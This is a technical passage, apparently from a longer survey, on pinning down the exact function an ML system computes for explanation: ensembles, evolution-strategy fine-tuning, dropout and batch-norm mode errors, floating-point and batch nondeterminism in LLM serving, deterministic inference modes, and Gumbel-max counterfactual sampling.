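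That is a good reason to report a spread of explanations if the question is what the training data support, but a weaker one if an engineer wants to know why the classifier on the grid raised an alarm last night. That classifier has one set of weights, and the other networks never ran. The right answer is that it relied on the sag, even if it learned to do so by accident. A spread of explanations describes a deployed system's behaviour only if the system uses the whole set of networks, as an ensemble does.

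The spread also depends on how the researcher builds the distribution. For the Laplace approximation in the *Unified Framework* paper, Chen and colleagues had to multiply the measured curvature of the loss by 1.75 × 10¹⁰ because the sampled weights otherwise varied too much. They chose the factor that made the sampled networks' confidence match their confidence on validation data. This criterion is sensible, but it concerns predictions. A different factor would have produced wider or narrower bands around the same explanation.

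The same paper has the clearest test of whether averaging over networks improves the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained five small networks that differed only in their seeds, and explained them by occlusion, which masks each stretch of the signal in turn and records how the probability changes. They generated the signals themselves, so they knew where each fault was. They excluded eight of the 15 fault types because those faults fill most of the signal, so almost any highlighted stretch would score well. On the other seven, the overlap between the highlighted stretch and the real fault rose from 0.257 for a single network to 0.299 for the average of five, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap rose from 0.618 to 0.773 for swells (temporary rises in voltage) but fell from 0.654 to 0.601 for oscillatory transients.

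Part of the improvement may come from the ensemble rather than from the method used to explain it. The five networks together were also slightly more accurate, at 98.1 percent against 97.7. Agreement with the real fault tests whether a model relies on the right part of the input, so a faithful explanation of a bad model would fail that test.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works with a population, so it usually ends with more than one candidate. Choosing the one with the highest score is the obvious option, and it gives a fixed function if the record includes which data produced the scores and how the researcher broke ties. Scores on a small test set are partly luck, and the best of several hundred candidates was probably luckier than most, so it is wise to score it again on new data. When the search rewards both accuracy and simplicity, there may be no single winner, and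 a person has to choose among the compromises.

The alternative is to keep several candidates and combine their outputs by majority vote. Suppose a search for fraud rules ends with three good ones. One flags transfers above £9,000, another flags transfers above £2,000 to a new payee, and the third flags transfers to foreign banks. A customer sends £3,000 to a new payee at a domestic bank. If the new-payee rule scored best and the bank uses only that rule, it flags the transfer, but under a majority vote the transfer goes through because only one of the three rules applies.

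Both systems are fixed functions, and both are easy to explain at this size. A vote among 50 candidates of ten rules each is still a fixed function, but following it means reading 500 rules. An ensemble can therefore lose the readability that was the reason for evolving rules. That loss may be worthwhile if the vote is much more accurate, which the bank can measure.

Recent work on language models mostly avoids the choice. It uses evolution strategies, a branch of evolutionary search in which the population is temporary. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights, which means training them further after their main training. In each round they make 30 copies of the current model and add a different random disturbance to all the weights of each copy. The copies answer the same questions with greedy decoding,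 so that differences in score come from the weights and not from the sampler. The researchers then rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and move the original model towards the disturbances that scored well:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + (α/N) Σ_n Z_n ε_n.

Here N is the number of copies, ε_n is the disturbance given to copy n before scaling, Z_n is that copy's rescaled score, and α is the step size.

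Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and the search makes two copies of it. The disturbances are +1 and −1, multiplied by 0.1, so the copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9. If they score 0.6 and 0.4, the rescaled scores are +1 and −1. With α = 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.025 × (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = 1.05, which neither copy had. The search then discards the copies and starts the next round from 1.05.

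So the method ends with one weight vector, as SGD does, and there is no best individual to pick. During training, Qiu and colleagues store only a random seed for each copy in the population and regenerate its disturbance when they need it. In principle, someone with the starting weights, the seeds and the scores could rebuild the final model, apart from rounding differences.

On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the evolution strategy raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0 to 60.5 percent correct. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to fine-tune from scores, reached at most 32.5 percent with the same model. Reinforcement learning normally varies the model's outputs at random, whereas the evolution strategy varies its weights.

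An evolution strategy produces a single set of weights, θ, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as optimising a distribution of solutions. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) states the goal as finding the θ whose randomly perturbed copies have the highest average reward. The distribution helps to choose θ, but users run θ itself, so an explanation of one of the perturbed copies would describe a slightly different model.

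Other 2026 papers extend the method without changing what it produces. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because the score depends jointly on an answer and the model's report about that answer, which is awkward for ordinary gradient training. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses a way to disturb a model's weights using fewer random numbers. The program draws one number for each row and column of a weight table, then multiplies the row and column numbers to get the change for each entry, instead of drawing a separate number for every entry. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and by the paper's formula, the variance from random sampling rises by only about 0.1 percent. The shortcut also introduces a systematic error, which shrinks as the disturbances get smaller.

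### When the frozen model is the wrong one

A system with the right weights may still not compute the intended function. The most common mistake is probably leaving the network in training mode. In libraries such as PyTorch, some layers calculate differently in training mode than in evaluation mode, even though the weights are the same.

Dropout is one of them. Suppose two internal units each add 1 to a logit. In evaluation mode the logit is 2, and the probability is σ(2) = 0.881. In training mode, the program drops each unit with probability ½ and doubles the ones that remain, which keeps the average logit at 2. The logit is then 0, 2, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982. Their average is 0.811, so leaving dropout on by mistake shifts the average answer as well as making the answers vary. The mistake is easy to detect because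 ten runs on the same input give outputs that differ by far more than rounding could explain.

Some researchers deliberately leave dropout on at test time, which Sabuncu lists as a way to draw samples from a distribution of models. Bykov and colleagues did this with VGG16, an image classifier that its makers trained in the ordinary way, and obtained a spread of explanations from a single weight file. With dropout on, the system belongs with the fresh draws in the table above. If the researcher saves the list of dropped units for each of, say, 20 passes and always averages over those 20, the system becomes a fixed function again.

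Batch normalisation causes a less obvious failure. The layer subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode, both numbers are constants saved during training, and a full specification of θ has to include them. In training mode, the layer calculates them from the current batch. If a unit has the value 3 for one transfer and 1 for the only other transfer in the batch, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the first transfer's value becomes (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If the other transfer's value is 5 instead, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is still 1, and the first transfer's value becomes (3 − 4)/1 = −1.

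Repeating the same batch reveals dropout but not batch normalisation in training mode, which gives the same result each time. To detect it, one has to run the same input alongside different inputs. The arithmetic can still cause tiny differences, but not a change of sign. Training mode usually also updates the model's saved constants on every run, which can be checked by comparing the file before and after. Researchers who want dropout during sampling need to switch on only the dropout layers, because switching the whole network to training mode changes batch normalisation as well.

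A training run can also leave several plausible sets of weights, including the last set. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss, which need not be the last. Other teams keep a running average of the weights over the later part of training. The one-weight model from the start of this section shows why averaging can help. If training keeps alternating between the same two examples, the weight ends up jumping between 1.67, after each step on (1, 1), and 2.33, after each step on (1, 3). The average of these is 2, the weight that minimises the average loss on the two examples.

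At x = 1, the model outputs 1.67 or 2.33 with the last weight and 2 with the average. Each of these three systems always gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning it won't reveal that someone has loaded the wrong file. The mistake shows up when the outputs don't match saved reference outputs or the accuracy differs from the published figure. Averaged weights also need their own batch-normalisation constants, and a model that uses them with the old constants may perform badly for no obvious reason.

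Continued learning raises a different problem, because the weights change on purpose. Suppose the bank deploys the model with w = 1.75, and an employee then reports that the correct answer for x = 1 was 1. One more SGD step moves the weight to 1.75 − 0.5 × (1.75 − 1) = 1.375. The system then answers the same question with 1.75 on Monday and 1.375 on Tuesday. The model is still a definite function on each day, so the bank can explain Monday's decision as long as it kept Monday's weights. If it saved only the latest version, it can explain the current model but not Monday's decision.

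This kind of change makes the answers to a fixed set of test questions drift as the weights are updated. Some systems appear to learn even though their weights are constant. For example, a chat assistant may store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. The notes change the input while the function stays the same, so an explanation has to include them.

Users of a hosted model may not know that its weights have changed. A company can replace the model behind a product, or change the hidden instructions that it adds to each prompt, without changing the product's name. A replacement typically changes the answers to many test questions on the same day. A handful of questions may be enough to detect this if the service reports probabilities, but the test needs more calls if the service returns only sampled answers. In the refund example, the program escalates the case 20.2 percent of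 the time. Over 20 calls, the measured share typically varies by about 9 percentage points by chance, so a new version that escalates 25 percent of the time would go unnoticed. Over 1,000 calls, it typically varies by about 1.3 points, and the change would stand out.

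## Fixing the arithmetic so that the same input gives the same output

A language model with fixed weights and greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, often gives different answers to the same question because of rounding in its arithmetic. This happens even when its hidden instructions haven't changed.

### From rounding to different text

Computers store most fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Real formats use binary digits, but they also lose the smaller number in a sum when the two numbers differ enough in size. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change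 the total.

These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the true total of 0.

Language models usually run on less precise numbers than Python's. A common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and only 7 of them for the fraction, so the next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. But 1 + 0.0016 rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the fraction, gives the same total in both orders.

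A model's logits are computed through a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, and the grouping of those terms can depend on how many requests the graphics processor (GPU) is handling. Servers process requests from many users together as a batch. Each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. For example, an attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, may sum over 1,000 of them. The software might do this in one pass or as four sums of 250, and the two methods round differently.

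The logits therefore shift slightly with the size of the batch. These shifts usually don't change which token greedy decoding picks. In the refund example, looking up the order scores 2.5 and the next best action 1.35, so rounding would have to close a gap of 1.15 to change the choice. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a shift can reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at a single token. In one, "know" has a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91, while in the other, "have" leads by 46.65 percent to 46.64. The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of about 0.125 between the two logits. That is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so for logits of that size a single rounding step would be enough to produce a tie.

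From then on, the model is continuing two different texts, and the answers can drift far apart.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different versions of the answer, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Because only 8 outputs differed from the rest at that point, most of the 80 versions must have split later.

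He then replaced the routines that do the sums with batch-invariant ones, whose result for one input does not depend on which other inputs the GPU processes with it. All 1,000 answers were then identical. For attention, the replacement splits the sum into blocks of fixed size. With 1,000 earlier tokens and blocks of 256, it always makes three full blocks and one of 232, however busy the server is.

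He measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a program for serving language models, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard version. He had not put much work into making the new routines fast.

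According to Thinking Machines Lab, parallel execution is usually not the cause of the variation, though many writers blame it. Parallel execution makes results unpredictable when each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, because the order of the additions then depends on the order in which the cores finish. These operations, called atomic adds, are usually absent from the calculation that takes a prompt to its logits. As a check, Horace He multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 tables of BF16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, with the cores working in parallel, and got the same result to the last bit every time.

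In another test, He multiplied one row of numbers by a table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, where each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Repeating either calculation on the same machine gives exactly the same result, so the difference comes only from the change in batch size. The same thing can happen on processors other than GPUs.

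So the server computes a fixed function of all the requests in the batch, but each user supplies only one of them and cannot see the rest. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write this function as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).

The output can depend on the prompt, the random seed for choosing tokens, the model's code and weights, the deployment (the serving program, the type of GPU and how many there are), tuning choices the operator makes in advance, and the state of the batch. The system is batch-invariant if changing the state of the batch never changes the output. If it is not batch-invariant, the output still has a definite cause, and an operator who recorded the state of the batch could in principle repeat the calculation, whereas a race between cores would leave no such record.

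Yuan and colleagues, among others, say that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order in which numbers are added. Their experiments don't show whether this is true, because they compared different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and types of GPU, each of which can change the order even if thread scheduling has no effect on it.

### How much the answers and probabilities vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in BF16, in FP32, and in FP16, which has 16 bits like BF16 but uses 10 of them for the fraction. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points,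 across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Type | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ordinary | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Output length probably explains much of the difference between the reasoning models and the others. Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048, and each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. They also found that in reasoning models the two most likely tokens often have very close probabilities.

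For the first model, more than 90 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than FP32.

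Higher precision reduces rounding error, but the order of addition still affects the result, so the top-ranked token can still change when two tokens' scores are close enough. Batch-invariant routines remove the effect of the batch at any precision, but results can still differ between types of GPU.

Comparing output text reveals only the rounding differences that change a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities instead. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16, each on a single processor, and repeated the test on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. They put each of ten multiple-choice questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other questions, and ran each configuration 50 times. At every step, they recorded the difference between the highest and lowest probability for each of the ten most likely tokens,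 stopping where any two runs first chose different tokens.

About 90 percent of these spreads were below 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent reached 5 percent. The large spreads occurred for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Results were similar across the models, the four types of processor, and four sizes of one model, from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

The softmax formula explains the pattern, since Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the first has probability p = σ(z₁ − z₂), and a small change δ in the gap between the logits changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If the gap grows by 0.125, a probability of 0.500 rises to 0.531, but a probability of 0.990 rises only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues describe the variation as about equal from 0.1 to 0.9. By the formula, it should be nearly three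 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1 or 0.9, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at the other two.

Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches and Fu and colleagues found more with large ones, but they measured different things. For each batch size, Yuan and colleagues compared configurations with different numbers of GPUs, whereas Fu and colleagues used one processor and compared repeated runs of a question processed alongside others. Both papers offer only tentative explanations, so neither trend is a safe rule for choosing a batch size.

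### When other users' requests change the calculation itself

In some models, the rest of the batch can affect an answer by more than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to a few. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding alone can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights.

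In some designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that other inputs can then fill an expert's places and change which experts handle a given token. The method in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) deliberately makes routing depend on the batch to speed up generation. It tries to use fewer different experts per batch, while each token keeps a base set of its own highest-scoring experts.

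This dependence on the rest of the batch would remain even if the computer made no rounding errors, so more precise arithmetic cannot remove it. Batch-invariant routines cannot remove it either, and Xin and colleagues state that their method requires each request's output to depend mathematically only on its own input. Many mixture-of-experts models meet this condition, including Qwen3-235B, whose 1,000 identical answers about Feynman show that the routing in that set-up did not let other requests affect the text. For a model that does not meet the condition, an explanation of one answer has to include the rest of the batch, or at least a record of which experts each token used.

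### Deterministic serving in 2026

Operators can now switch on deterministic modes in the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, its mode guarantees the same output regardless of the size or order of the batch, but may be slower. When several GPUs share a model, the guarantee does not yet cover sums across GPUs if the size of the data being summed isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, though none of the models that vLLM's developers have validated has this problem.

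A request's output can depend on where the server splits a long prompt, as well as on which other requests are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 post from the group behind SGLang, gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The server would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the location of the split depends on the first prompt's length. SGLang's deterministic mode moves the split back to a multiple of 2,048, the block size of its sums. In 50 trials on one test with varying batches, the standard mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode took 34 percent longer on average with the two faster attention routines, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

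Other researchers have measured larger slowdowns. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto the slower routines, which cut tokens per second by 56 percent in one test. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent. It proposes padding batches to fixed shapes instead, because most of the fast routines give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same.

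Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result because the software picks different routines or settings for different batch sizes. They fix those choices before deployment. On four GPUs, with the choices tuned to the workload, generating a token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in the standard modes, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. These are the developers' own measurements, and choices tuned for one type of workload can be very slow on another. Still, the results suggest that the slowdown is becoming a weaker reason to do without determinism. Xin and colleagues also found that changing only the load on standard SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

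A mode described as deterministic may not be deterministic for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both reach. They tested recent versions of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both programs failed some comparisons in all four kinds of test, including the one that changed only the batch. They note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and many would be too small to change the text. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they support it with machine-checked proofs, but it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang and slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

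A server generates an answer one token at a time, but an analyst examining the model usually feeds it the whole finished text at once. One of their tests compared the logits from these two procedures on Llama 3.1 8B. In vLLM's standard mode, only 53 of 384 sets matched exactly. The numbers an analyst examines therefore often differ slightly from those that produced the text, even on the same machine.

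### Exact repetition or a stated tolerance

An analyst can aim for exact repetition on one machine or agreement within a stated tolerance across machines. Exact repetition requires the same weights, software version, type and number of GPUs, and either batch-invariant routines or the same batch every time. Someone who controls the machine can keep the batch the same by running each input alone. Any difference between two runs, even in the last digit, then means something has changed.

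But a repeatable result on the analyst's machine may not be what the original system computed. Suppose the bank's server gave a transfer a fraud probability of 0.9002 in a large batch last night, just above the threshold of 0.9, and the analyst, running it alone this morning, gets 0.8998 every time. The analyst would then be explaining why the network did not flag the transfer, even though it was flagged last night. The bank can avoid this confusion by saving the probability along with the decision. Customers of a hosted model usually don't have this option, because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a fixed seed usually cannot remove variation that comes from the provider's servers.

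Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a tolerance for a related problem, checking that a provider really runs the model it advertises. The checker feeds the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and asks, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen after the same preceding text. A flipped token then counts as one disagreement instead of derailing the rest of the comparison. With greedy decoding, the size of a disagreement is

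δ = ℓ(t̂) − ℓ(t*),

where ℓ gives the copy's logits, t̂ is the token it prefers and t* is the token that the provider returned. A near-tie gives a δ close to 0. With random choice of tokens, the provider and the checker also have to share a seed, and more than 98 percent of tokens then matched.

Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by running the correct model on different GPUs, and on four GPUs instead of one, to measure how large harmless disagreements get. From 300 tokens, they could then detect almost perfectly when a model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits. The method was less sensitive on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B. One other software library ran this model correctly but produced disagreements about as large as those from a deliberate loss of precision. The researchers left that library out of their main results and say that users must decide whether such differences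 count as noise. Even without it, the standard score could reliably detect a small change in the sampler's settings only when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, because a tolerance wide enough for many machines can hide such a change.

### When rounding matters to an explanation

Rounding hardly matters when one token is much more probable than the others. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, an explanation of why it ranks that token first will hold on any machine that runs the model correctly. An explanation of the probabilities themselves will also hold if it doesn't depend on their last digits.

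At a near-tie, the right explanation depends on the question. An explanation of why the model placed Feynman's birth in New York can cover all 1,000 answers. But a particular answer says "New York City" instead of "Queens" because the two continuations scored almost equally and rounding decided between them. Crediting that choice to a word in the prompt would be a mistake, although the word could still explain why both options scored so highly.

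In a long generation, at least one token is likely to change between runs. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change is about 10 percent over 100 tokens, 63 percent over 1,000, and nearly 100 percent over 10,000. Anyone explaining a long chain of thought should therefore state whether the explanation covers only that particular text or also the conclusions the model reaches when it generates a different one.

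Repeated runs can show why the same input gives different outputs. The analyst first runs the input alone several times on one machine, where the logits should match exactly. If they don't, the cause could be an atomic add or a layer left in training mode. Next, the analyst runs the input in batches of different sizes, alongside both long and short inputs, and finds the first token at which two outputs differ. A tiny gap between the top logits at that token suggests rounding. A gap much larger than the usual change in logits between runs suggests another cause, such as different weights or batch-dependent routing.

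Counting different outputs is an inefficient way to find near-ties. Only 8 of the 1,000 answers took the "New York City" branch, so 50 runs would miss it about two times in three, and it would take about 370 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the risk from the token probabilities of a single run. They have not tested how well this predicts changes in the text, but the near-tie at "Queens" should be visible in the probabilities of any one of the 1,000 answers.

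## Fixing or modelling the random choice of outputs

Batch-invariant arithmetic makes a model's logits repeatable, but most chat assistants would still give different answers to the same question because their samplers draw each token at random from the model's probabilities.

### From logits to a token

Before the draw, most systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. The softmax formula becomes

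p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature gives the most likely tokens more of the probability, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. For the refund request, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that looking up the order has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. The probability of denying the request rises from 0.001 to 0.019 to 0.079. Anyone who quotes a model's probability of doing something therefore has to give the temperature. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting.

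Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the refund program would keep only two actions, looking up the order and escalating the case, whose probabilities add up to 0.839. It would rescale these probabilities to 0.759 and 0.241. The program could then never deny this request, although the network still gives denial a score.

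All these steps are fixed arithmetic, so a language model with its temperature and cut-offs is a fixed function from a context (the prompt and the text so far) to a list of probabilities. The random step comes next, when the sampler draws a token from this list. The program then adds the token to the context and calculates the next list.

Hydari and Iqbal write the process in two ways, here without their index for the agent's round:

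Y ~ D_λ(P_θ(· | S))

Y = D_λ(P_θ(· | S), R)

Y is the output text, S is the information the system has at that moment, P_θ gives the model's token probabilities, and D_λ is the decoding procedure with its settings λ, such as the temperature. The sign ~ means that Y is drawn at random. R is the state of the pseudo-random generator, and fixing its value makes the output deterministic. Both formulas describe the same program. The one without R covers every text the program might produce, and including R specifies which text it does produce.

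Two copies of a model that start with the same context and the same random number generator state will produce the same text, provided their arithmetic is repeatable. They calculate the same probabilities and use the same random number, so they get the same token. Their contexts and generator states therefore still match at the next token, and so on to the end of the text.

### Three specifications

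An explanation of a language model's output can be about the probabilities, the greedy output, or the output for a given context and noise. The right choice depends on what someone wants to know.

The probabilities are the right thing to explain when a question is about tendencies, such as how often the refund program denies a request, or whether a word in the prompt makes denial more likely. The program can print the probability of every possible next token, but there are too many longer texts to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens. Anyone with the model can still calculate the probability of a particular text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and can estimate how common a kind of text is, such as a refusal, by drawing many samples.

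Greedy output is convenient for checking whether a software update has changed a system's behaviour, because it gives one text per prompt and needs no random numbers. But it can be a poor guide to what a sampled system usually does. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, while after "No", one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses the most probable text, which starts with "No" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

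Suzuki and Wang define an AI as a function from context and noise to an output. This is the right function to explain when the question is about one text that the system actually produced. If the refund program had a 0.019 probability of denying a customer's request and did deny it, a full explanation has to include the random number, which fell between 0.981 and 1. An engineer can also use this function to change the prompt, keep the noise the same, and check whether the program would still have denied the request.

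Diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture, can be specified in the same way. With fixed weights and arithmetic, the picture is a function of the prompt, the starting noise, and any noise the sampler adds along the way. An engineer can keep all the noise the same, change "a cat on a sofa" to "a dog on a sofa", and see how that change affects a particular picture.

### The Gumbel-max method

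The result of changing the prompt while keeping the noise fixed depends on how the sampler uses the noise. For example, a model choosing between "tea", "coffee" and "water", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 1.

The Gumbel-max method is one way to draw a token from the softmax probabilities. It adds a separate random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum. To get each number, the program draws a fraction u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). For example, the fractions 0.26, 0.72 and 0.51 give about −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4. Random numbers generated this way follow a Gumbel distribution, so the method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

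| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Sum if the logit of "tea" is 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | **2.3** |
| coffee | 1 | 1.1 | **2.1** | 2.1 |
| water | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sampler picks "coffee". Editing the prompt to mention that it is four in the afternoon raises the logit of "tea" to 2.6. With the same noise, the sampler then picks "tea", so the edit would have changed the answer.

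Inverse-distribution sampling, the method from the first section, instead draws one random fraction and picks the token whose stretch of the line from 0 to 1 contains it. If the fraction is 0.80, the sampler picks "coffee", whose stretch runs from 0.665 to 0.910. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.784, 0.158 and 0.058, so the stretch for "coffee" runs from 0.784 to 0.942. That stretch also contains 0.80, so the sampler would still pick "coffee".

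Both samplers give every token the right probability before and after the edit. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that data alone cannot distinguish between mechanisms that match in this way. A company that runs its own model can read the sampler's code to determine what would have happened in its system. Someone who has only the text has to assume a mechanism, and their answer depends partly on that assumption.

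There are reasons to prefer the Gumbel-max method when the mechanism is unknown. If the fraction in the inverse method is 0.93, the sampler picks "water" before the edit and "coffee" after it. This switch is odd because the edit favoured "tea" and didn't change the odds between "coffee" and "water". The Gumbel-max method can't make it, since the sums for "coffee" and "water" stay the same. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability, meaning that the outcome changes to another option only if that option has become more likely relative to the one that occurred. The inverse method also depends on the arbitrary order of tokens in the vocabulary.

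*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a further argument for the Gumbel-max method. If a sampler chooses among more than two options by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and picking the largest sum, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. Samplers can work in other ways, though, and the paper acknowledges that other mechanisms also have counterfactual stability. The Gumbel-max method is therefore a sensible convention, but only the sampler's code could show that it is right for a particular system.

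### Noise that nobody stored

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that rerunning a model with the same seed is often not enough to reuse its noise. Suppose an engineer wants to know how an answer would have continued with a different word in its first sentence, and feeds the altered sentence back to the model as part of the input. A freshly seeded generator starts from its first random number, but the original answer had already used that number and many more by the end of the sentence. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at every token. By their count, this takes 16 integers per token in PyTorch, far less than storing one noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

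When the noise is lost, Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise that could have produced the observed text. In the tea example, the observer knows the logits and that the sampler picked "coffee". The program draws the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z_j), which is 2.41 here. It then draws a smaller sum for each of the other tokens, conditioned on being below the winning one, and subtracts each token's logit from its sum. If the sums are 2.1 for "coffee", 1.7 for "tea" and 0.4 for "water", the subtraction gives the noise in the table.

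Other draws would give different noise that also fits, so the answer to what would have happened is now a probability. After the edit, "coffee" is still chosen in 65 percent of cases (0.158 divided by 0.245) and "tea" is chosen in the rest. With inverse-distribution sampling and the tokens in the order given above, the figure for "coffee" is only 52 percent. Listing "coffee" first would raise it to 65 percent.

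### Tests of replayed noise

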